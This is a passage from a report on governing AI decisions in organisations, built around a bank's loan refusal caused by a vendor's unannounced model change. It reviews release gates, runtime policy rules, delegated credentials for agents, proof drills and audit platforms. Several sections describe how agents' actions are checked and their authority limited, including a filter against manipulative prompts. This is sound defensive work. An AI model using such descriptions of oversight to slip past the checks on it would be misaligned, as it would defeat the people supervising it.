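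Decoupling explains the employers' behaviour less well. On Meyer and Rowan's account, many employers would have published audits that changed nothing, but most published none. Even an audit done for show costs money, and employers apparently saw no need for one when nobody was checking.

The refused loan is a different kind of failure. Nobody at the bank knew that the vendor had changed its model, so there was no warning to ignore. An incomplete register and a yearly review explain this better than a compliance officer's lack of power. That lack of power would matter later, if an officer noticed a run of misread payslips and the head of lending refused to pause the reader.

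Public inquiries tend to focus on suppressed or neglected warnings, because warnings leave written records while unnoticed faults leave little to investigate. Robodebt and Local Law 144 therefore probably make such warnings look more important, and unseen changes less important, than they are across all organisations. Both cases also involve failures by public bodies, and a private bank, with competitors and a supervisor, may fail differently.

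### Whether the gap can be closed

The six explanations all imply that a better arrangement would bring governance into the work. Jafari and colleagues argue instead that companies cannot resolve the tension between getting value from AI and using it responsibly, and should manage it as a paradox. In the management theory they draw on, a paradox consists of elements that contradict but also depend on each other, and that persist over time. A bank that deploys AI carelessly will eventually lose money through fines and lost customers, but one that is too cautious will lose business to its competitors. Whenever a bank finds a balance, a new model or law upsets it.

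On this account, looking for the best trade-off makes things worse, because the company adjusts to last year's conditions, finds they have changed, and adjusts again, always too late. The preprint proposes four other strategies: accepting the tension, alternating between speed and caution, separating risky uses from safe ones, and finding designs that serve both aims.

The paper's mathematics does not support its claim that the gap is permanent. Its test for a paradox requires that no single arrangement gives both the highest value and the lowest risk, which is true of almost any ordinary trade-off. A driver cannot get the shortest journey and the lowest risk of a crash at the same speed, but can choose a speed without a theory of paradox. The fourth strategy, as written, is to maximise value while keeping risk below a limit, which is itself a trade-off calculation.

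Their formula for how fast the tension grows also includes the factor

1 − e^(−τ/τ₀)

where τ is the delay before the organisation responds to a change and τ₀ is a constant. If the delay equals τ₀, the factor is about 0.63. If the organisation cuts the delay to a tenth of that, the factor falls to about 0.10, and with no delay it is zero and the tension stops growing. The model therefore gives a reason to review systems sooner after they change, and little reason to accept the gap.

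The evidence for the framework is slight. Twelve experts gave it average scores of 5.4 to 6.1 out of 7, and Jafari and colleagues applied it to four organisations. They acknowledge that it still needs large-scale testing.

Even so, part of their argument is convincing. Staff who spend time on payslips have less time for other customers, and with each new model the bank has to decide again how much checking is enough. The bank would also be right to separate uses by risk and check credit decisions more strictly than a spam filter. But many failures of governance involve no such dilemma. Officials could have found out whether averaging was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission judged it very likely that, if officials had sought competent independent legal advice before the proposal went to Cabinet, the scheme would not have gone ahead without new legislation, if at all.

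## Building checks into the work itself

The Robodebt inquiry recommended that legal advice accompany a proposal to Cabinet, so that ministers would have it when they decided. An organisation can likewise build mandatory checks into an automated process. These checks can happen before a change to the system goes live, while the system is handling a case, or after a decision has gone out.

### Before a change goes live

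Software teams usually install new versions through a delivery pipeline, a program that builds each version, tests it and copies it to the machines that customers use. A release gate is a step in the pipeline that blocks installation unless the version meets set conditions, such as passing a test or getting a manager's approval.

A passed test means little if nobody can tell what the team tested. *From Traceability to Justifiability* describes a pipeline that had a gate and a suite of tests but still approved a release when the field for identifying the tested system was empty in all fourteen test records. The preprint therefore sets four "continuity conditions" for a release. The table applies them to the vendor's new payslip reader.

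| Condition | What has to match | After the vendor's change |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The program that people tested and the program that went live, compared by hash | May still hold, if only the model behind the program changed |
| Behaviour | The whole configuration that people tested (code, model, instructions, search settings, tools, runtime settings) and the one now running | Fails, because a different model is running |
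| Evidence | The test results and this configuration, not an earlier one | Fails, because the bank tested the old model |
| Authority | The approval and the thing released, with the right scope, from someone entitled to approve it, after the evidence existed | Fails, because the bank approved the old model |

Some settings, such as the database address, have to differ between a test system and a live one, so the organisation has to list in advance which parts must match. Without that list, the gate would either stop every release or compare nothing.

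The preprint also grades gates by depth, from 0 to 4:

- 0: the change goes live with no gate.
- 1: an entitled person approves it, without needing any evidence.
- 2: an automatic test must pass, but nothing ties the result to a particular version.
- 3: the test result carries a hash of the version that it tested.
- 4: the approval also refers to that hash.

The author does not treat level 2 as safer than level 1, because an approval and a test check different things.

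Levels 3 and 4 need tools that record what the team tested. The survey of 47 platforms covers 20 that deliver ordinary software and 27 that run models and agents. Judging by their documentation, this many keep each record by default:

| Record | Ordinary software (20) | Models and agents (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the program or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance | 0 | 11 |
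| Content-addressed identifier of the full configuration | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than a third of the platforms for models and agents record approvals by default, compared with about two-thirds of the others. AI models graded every platform twice, the second time without seeing the first grades. The two rounds agreed on 78 of 108 grades for the 27 model and agent platforms. They agreed more often on the bottom row, and on its own, the second round found no platform that keeps this record by default. Platforms are changing quickly. Anthropic's managed agents now give each full configuration a version number, while OpenAI plans to shut down its own versioning features on 30 November 2026 and leave customers to keep the record themselves.

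The author then compared what 30 public software projects promised with what outsiders could check. Fifteen of them used signing tools, which attach a signed statement of origin to a release, and all fifteen declared a level 3 gate. Seven of the fifteen published only source code on the release page, so there was no built program to check the claim against. The programs may be on other public sites, which the study did not examine. The author first graded these seven as shortfalls but withdrew the grades after an outside check. Outsiders could check seven of the other eight projects. Five of those had everything they had promised, and two had no signed statement that anyone could find. The author could not grade the eighth.

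These results concern whether records could support a claim and leave open whether deeper gates prevent bad decisions. The author has registered a separate study of the four conditions in practice but has not reported results from it.

A gate in the bank's own pipeline would never have run, because the vendor made the change and the bank installed nothing. The bank needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce each change and keep the old version running until the bank has tested the new one.

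The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the old model misread 1% of payslips and the new one misreads 3%. With 50 test payslips, the new model would make at least one mistake 78% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), but so would the old one 39% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If the bank rejected any model that made three or more mistakes, it would almost never reject the old model, but it would pass the new one about four times in five. With 1,000 test payslips, the old model would make about 10 mistakes on average and the new one about 30. If the bank rejected any model that made 18 or more, it would reject the new model about 99% of the time and the old one about 1% of the time. Staff would need about 17 hours to check 1,000 payslips at a minute each, but they could reuse the set.

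### While the system runs

A rule written as code is a condition that a program can evaluate for each proposed action. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for companies, the evaluation has three possible results: allow, deny, or wait until a person approves. A result can also come with a duty, such as storing the payslip image with the decision. The bank's rules for refusals might be:

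- Deny the sending of a refusal letter if the file has no officer's confirmation.
- Refer the application to an officer if the payslip reading differs by more than 10% from the income that the applicant typed.
- Allow everything else.

Under the second rule, an officer would have seen the refused applicant's payslip before the scoring model ran. The rule works only if the scoring model has to wait for the result. If the program that evaluates the rule only writes to a log, the bank will learn of the mismatch after it has sent the letter.

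Rules engines such as Open Policy Agent can already evaluate conditions like these. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) proposes also checking the evidence behind an action, so that the bank could require the payslip image as well as the figure taken from it.

Some breaches depend on the order of an agent's actions. A bank may allow an agent to read credit histories and to email outside firms, but not to email a firm after reading a customer's history. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that instructions, access rights and human approval cannot express rules that depend on earlier steps. It proposes a check before each action that considers the agent's previous steps, its identity and information that the organisation's agents share.

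### Whose authority an agent uses

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use an officer's login. If the bank's document-collecting agent did this, the log would show the officer opening forty files she never saw. Slocum (2026), in *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, warns that this shifts liability onto people who never approved the action. He was writing for IBM, which sells software for managing such access, but the problem exists whichever company's software is used.

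*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. The owner signs a credential that names the agent, its permissions and its start and end times, and can cancel it early. For example, the head of lending could sign one that lets the agent request documents and read credit histories until 6 p.m. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds limits by resource and by condition, such as one region only, and lets an agent pass part of its authority to another agent.

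Each handover should narrow the permission. Otherwise, the permission that reaches a tool is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the one somebody first granted, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls authority drift.

Limits on total amounts can fail when several agents work at once. Suppose a bank lets its agents approve small loans up to a daily total, and 3,000 euros of it remain. If two agents check the total at the same moment, each could approve a 3,000-euro loan, and together they would exceed the limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) avoids this by reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential. It also checks agents' authority against the same record the organisation keeps for its staff.

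How much authority an agent should have depends on how well people can check what it did. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting alone. He defines a "verifiability gap" for each decision:

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The first quantity rises with the agent's authority. A bank would struggle to quantify either one, but the formula shows that the bank can close the gap by keeping better records or giving the agent less authority.

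Han's proposal that firms renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially would not have helped here, because nobody at the bank knew of the change. An expiry date works even when nobody reports a change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that expired evidence cannot justify wider authority, and that an organisation may cut authority back faster than it extends it. If the bank had accepted the payslip reader's figures without a further check for only a day after the reader last passed the test with 1,000 payslips, the changed model would have processed at most about 1,000 applications instead of 7,000.

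Checking credentials alone would not have caught the misread income, because the payslip reader was allowed to read payslips. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of lending, benefit or insurance decisions with and without such controls.

### After the decision

An organisation may have a procedure for reconstructing decisions and still be unable to reconstruct one. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026), by Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a regular exercise in which staff pick a recent case that AI influenced and rebuild it from records within a set time. The file should contain:

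- the input, the output, the action and any human edits, all with times
- the system in force, including the model's identifier, its instructions and settings, and approvals of material changes
- the inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the person responsible for review, the checks that took place, and the reasons for any later changes

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some processes. If staff cannot complete the file, someone has to take charge of fixing the gap and rerun the drill. He does not treat a failure as proof of wrongdoing.

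Food companies already run similar exercises. The BRCGS food safety standard requires a traceability test at least once a year and expects companies to be able to finish it within four hours, according to *Can you share where you got this timeframe from?*, a forum post by Tony that quotes the clause. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland's *Audit of Traceability in Food and Food Products of Animal Origin* (2017) found that 14 of 16 businesses had a recall procedure, but only nine had tested one with a mock recall.

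Suppose the bank's internal auditor picks one of the refusals that followed the vendor's change. Staff find the payslip, the income, the score and the officer's code within a day. They can identify the system in force only as "reader-2", and the auditor should ask how they know that this name still refers to the model the bank tested. The drill has exposed the gap that hid the change. It is much less likely to find a wrong income. If 3% of payslips are misread, twelve monthly drills have only about a 31% chance of including a misread payslip (1 − 0.97¹²), and somebody still has to compare the payslip with the recorded income.

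Rerunning a case is less reliable than keeping its records, because the model may have changed since the decision. In Han's credit experiment, a routine model update changed one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal.

A rerun can reach the same answer by different steps, so a matching answer does not show that the original process was reproduced. In a test that *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes, an agent received the same faulty trade record three times and quarantined it each time. But it took different steps on the first run, the only one that included a call to escalate the case to a person. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes labelling each past decision by whether a replay is possible, degraded or impossible, and listing the missing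 evidence. That list would be useful in a drill report.

The applicant's challenge uses better information than a random drill because she knows what she earns. If the letter shows the income figure and it is wrong, she can send her payslip, and an officer can correct the file and approve the loan.

If the bank stops there, the next applicant with the same kind of payslip may have the same problem. After each upheld challenge or failed drill, the bank could give a named person a month to add the case to the test set, change a rule, or sign a reason for changing nothing. Adding the case would mean that the vendor's next version has to read the applicant's payslip. A changed rule should go through the release gate too, since a badly written rule can wrongly refuse people.

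### The refused loan at each point

The figures below are invented. They are based on 100 of the 1,000 daily applications triggering the income rule, partly because applicants confuse pay before and after tax, and on an officer needing five minutes for each.

| Check | What it would have caught | Delay | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | The new model's higher error rate, before any applicant met it | A day or two for the vendor's release | 17 hours to prepare the payslips, then about an hour for each release |
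| Income rule | Her wrong income, before the score | Up to a day for 100 applicants a day | About 8 hours a day |
| Monthly drill | The unreliable version name, but probably not her income | None for applicants | About 16 hours a month |
| Her challenge | Her wrong income, after the refusal | A week or more for her | Half an hour for her case, and about 29 hours to reread the other payslips |

The last figure assumes that staff can type the income from each of roughly 7,000 payslips in about 15 seconds.

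The gate takes little effort but depends on the vendor. It would also accept the old model, which misreads about ten payslips a day. The income rule would take up about a third of the three officers' combined day, but it would have caught this error whatever the vendor did. It is the best single choice for this fault, but it would not catch a wrong entry in the credit history. The bank would need another rule for that, or a letter that lets the applicant see the entry.

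### Checks that organisations already use

Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, collected 20 AI systems in real use by interviewing people who work with the systems and drawing a diagram of each process with them. The AI's output was final in four systems, and in four more it was final unless a check sent the case to a person. A person had to approve the output in five, and in the other seven people used it as material for their own work.

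The repository also sorts the rules governing these systems into five levels: ad hoc choices, an organisation's best practice, its formal policy, industry standards and regulation. All four systems whose output was final came under regulation, so the systems with the least human control had the strictest outside rules.

Some of the 20 have checks at the points described here. Before launch, a mental health triage tool needs signatures from a project board, a clinical design authority and a technical designer, and approval from a group of people with lived experience. At a lender, credit officers make the final decision on each loan, and how many of them review it depends partly on its size. An insurer's software rejects a claim by itself only if the claim is simple and the software's confidence in the refusal is high, and sends the rest to an analyst. The insurer's customers can appeal afterwards.

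The insurer's rule would let through a mistake made with high confidence. The lender's rule assigns more reviewers to larger loans, but three officers who see only the same incorrect income figure have no more information than one would.

Jorgensen and colleagues say that nothing in the repository shows whether these arrangements work. They recruited largely through their own networks and could not verify what interviewees told them. Most interviewees could not name any guidelines on good AI governance, and some realised only during the interview that their system contained more than one model, so a register that listed it as a single model would have been wrong.

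Naik and colleagues built their Traccia platform to turn traces into evidence of compliance, and demonstrate it on an AI loan assistant:

1. A developer starts Traccia with a command that declares the assistant high-risk.
2. A filter blocks requests that try to manipulate the model, and another replaces personal details such as email addresses.
3. Traccia records the model's name, response time and token counts, and stores hashes of the input and output.
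4. A reviewer approves or rejects the case in a part of the platform that also keeps reports of incidents.
5. The platform exports a package that matches each record to an article of the EU's AI Act.

Naik and colleagues claim that developers get all this without writing any compliance code, though developers in the example have to declare the risk level and wrap the filters around the input. The platform can also flag model calls that have no safety filter, which might have drawn attention to the payslip reader. But it mostly observes and alerts, and active blocking of agents is planned for later versions. Its standard alerts cover spending, retries, duration, token use and error rates. The platform could therefore produce a complete and correctly hashed evidence package for the refused loan with the wrong income in it.

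The developers also compared Traccia with eight competing products on criteria they chose themselves. Traccia was the only one that drew evidence for the AI Act from traces. Six of the competitors can evaluate model outputs automatically, which Traccia cannot yet do. Testing outputs against known answers would have exposed the problem with the new payslip reader. The demonstration shows that the software runs, but Naik and colleagues did not test whether it leads to better decisions or helps auditors find faults sooner.

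### Objections

Rules written as code cover only what somebody can express as a condition. A program can compare two incomes but cannot easily decide whether a refusal is fair to someone returning from unpaid leave. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules where they suffice, such as sending payments above a threshold to a person, and adds a language model's assessment where context matters, for example before an agent deletes files. This covers more cases, but the organisation then has to oversee the second model too. Often a simpler approach is enough, because a rule can flag a case for a person without deciding it. A rule can easily check whether an applicant reports unpaid leave in the month of the payslip, and an officer can then judge what that means for the application.

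Gates can also become formalities. US federal agencies must answer extra governance questions about AI uses that they classify as high-impact. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) found that 102 of the high-impact uses already running in 2025, or 44.9%, had no answer to the question about potential impacts. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of them, so the figure is weak evidence about other agencies. But some answers from other agencies lacked substance too. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that the impacts of a tool it was already using to screen job applicants "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

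A program can reject a blank field or an approval dated before the test it relies on, but it cannot reject an answer that merely fills the space. *From Traceability to Justifiability* concedes that its authority condition does not cover whether an approver thought about the release. The bank can test its gate as it can test its reviewers, by occasionally submitting a version it knows is faulty. If the gate lets that version through, the bank learns, before any applicant is harmed, that the approval was a formality.

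The large test is harder for small organisations to run. A lender with ten applications a day would need 100 days to collect 1,000 test payslips, and it has little power to make a vendor delay a release. Checks on single cases take much less work at that size. Typing in the income from ten payslips takes two and a half minutes a day, and Bouzoukas's drill uses only one case and requires no particular software. A small lender could therefore start with those two checks and leave the large test to a trade association, which could test each new version for all its members. The association would have to keep the payslips secret from the vendors, who could otherwise tune their models to pass.
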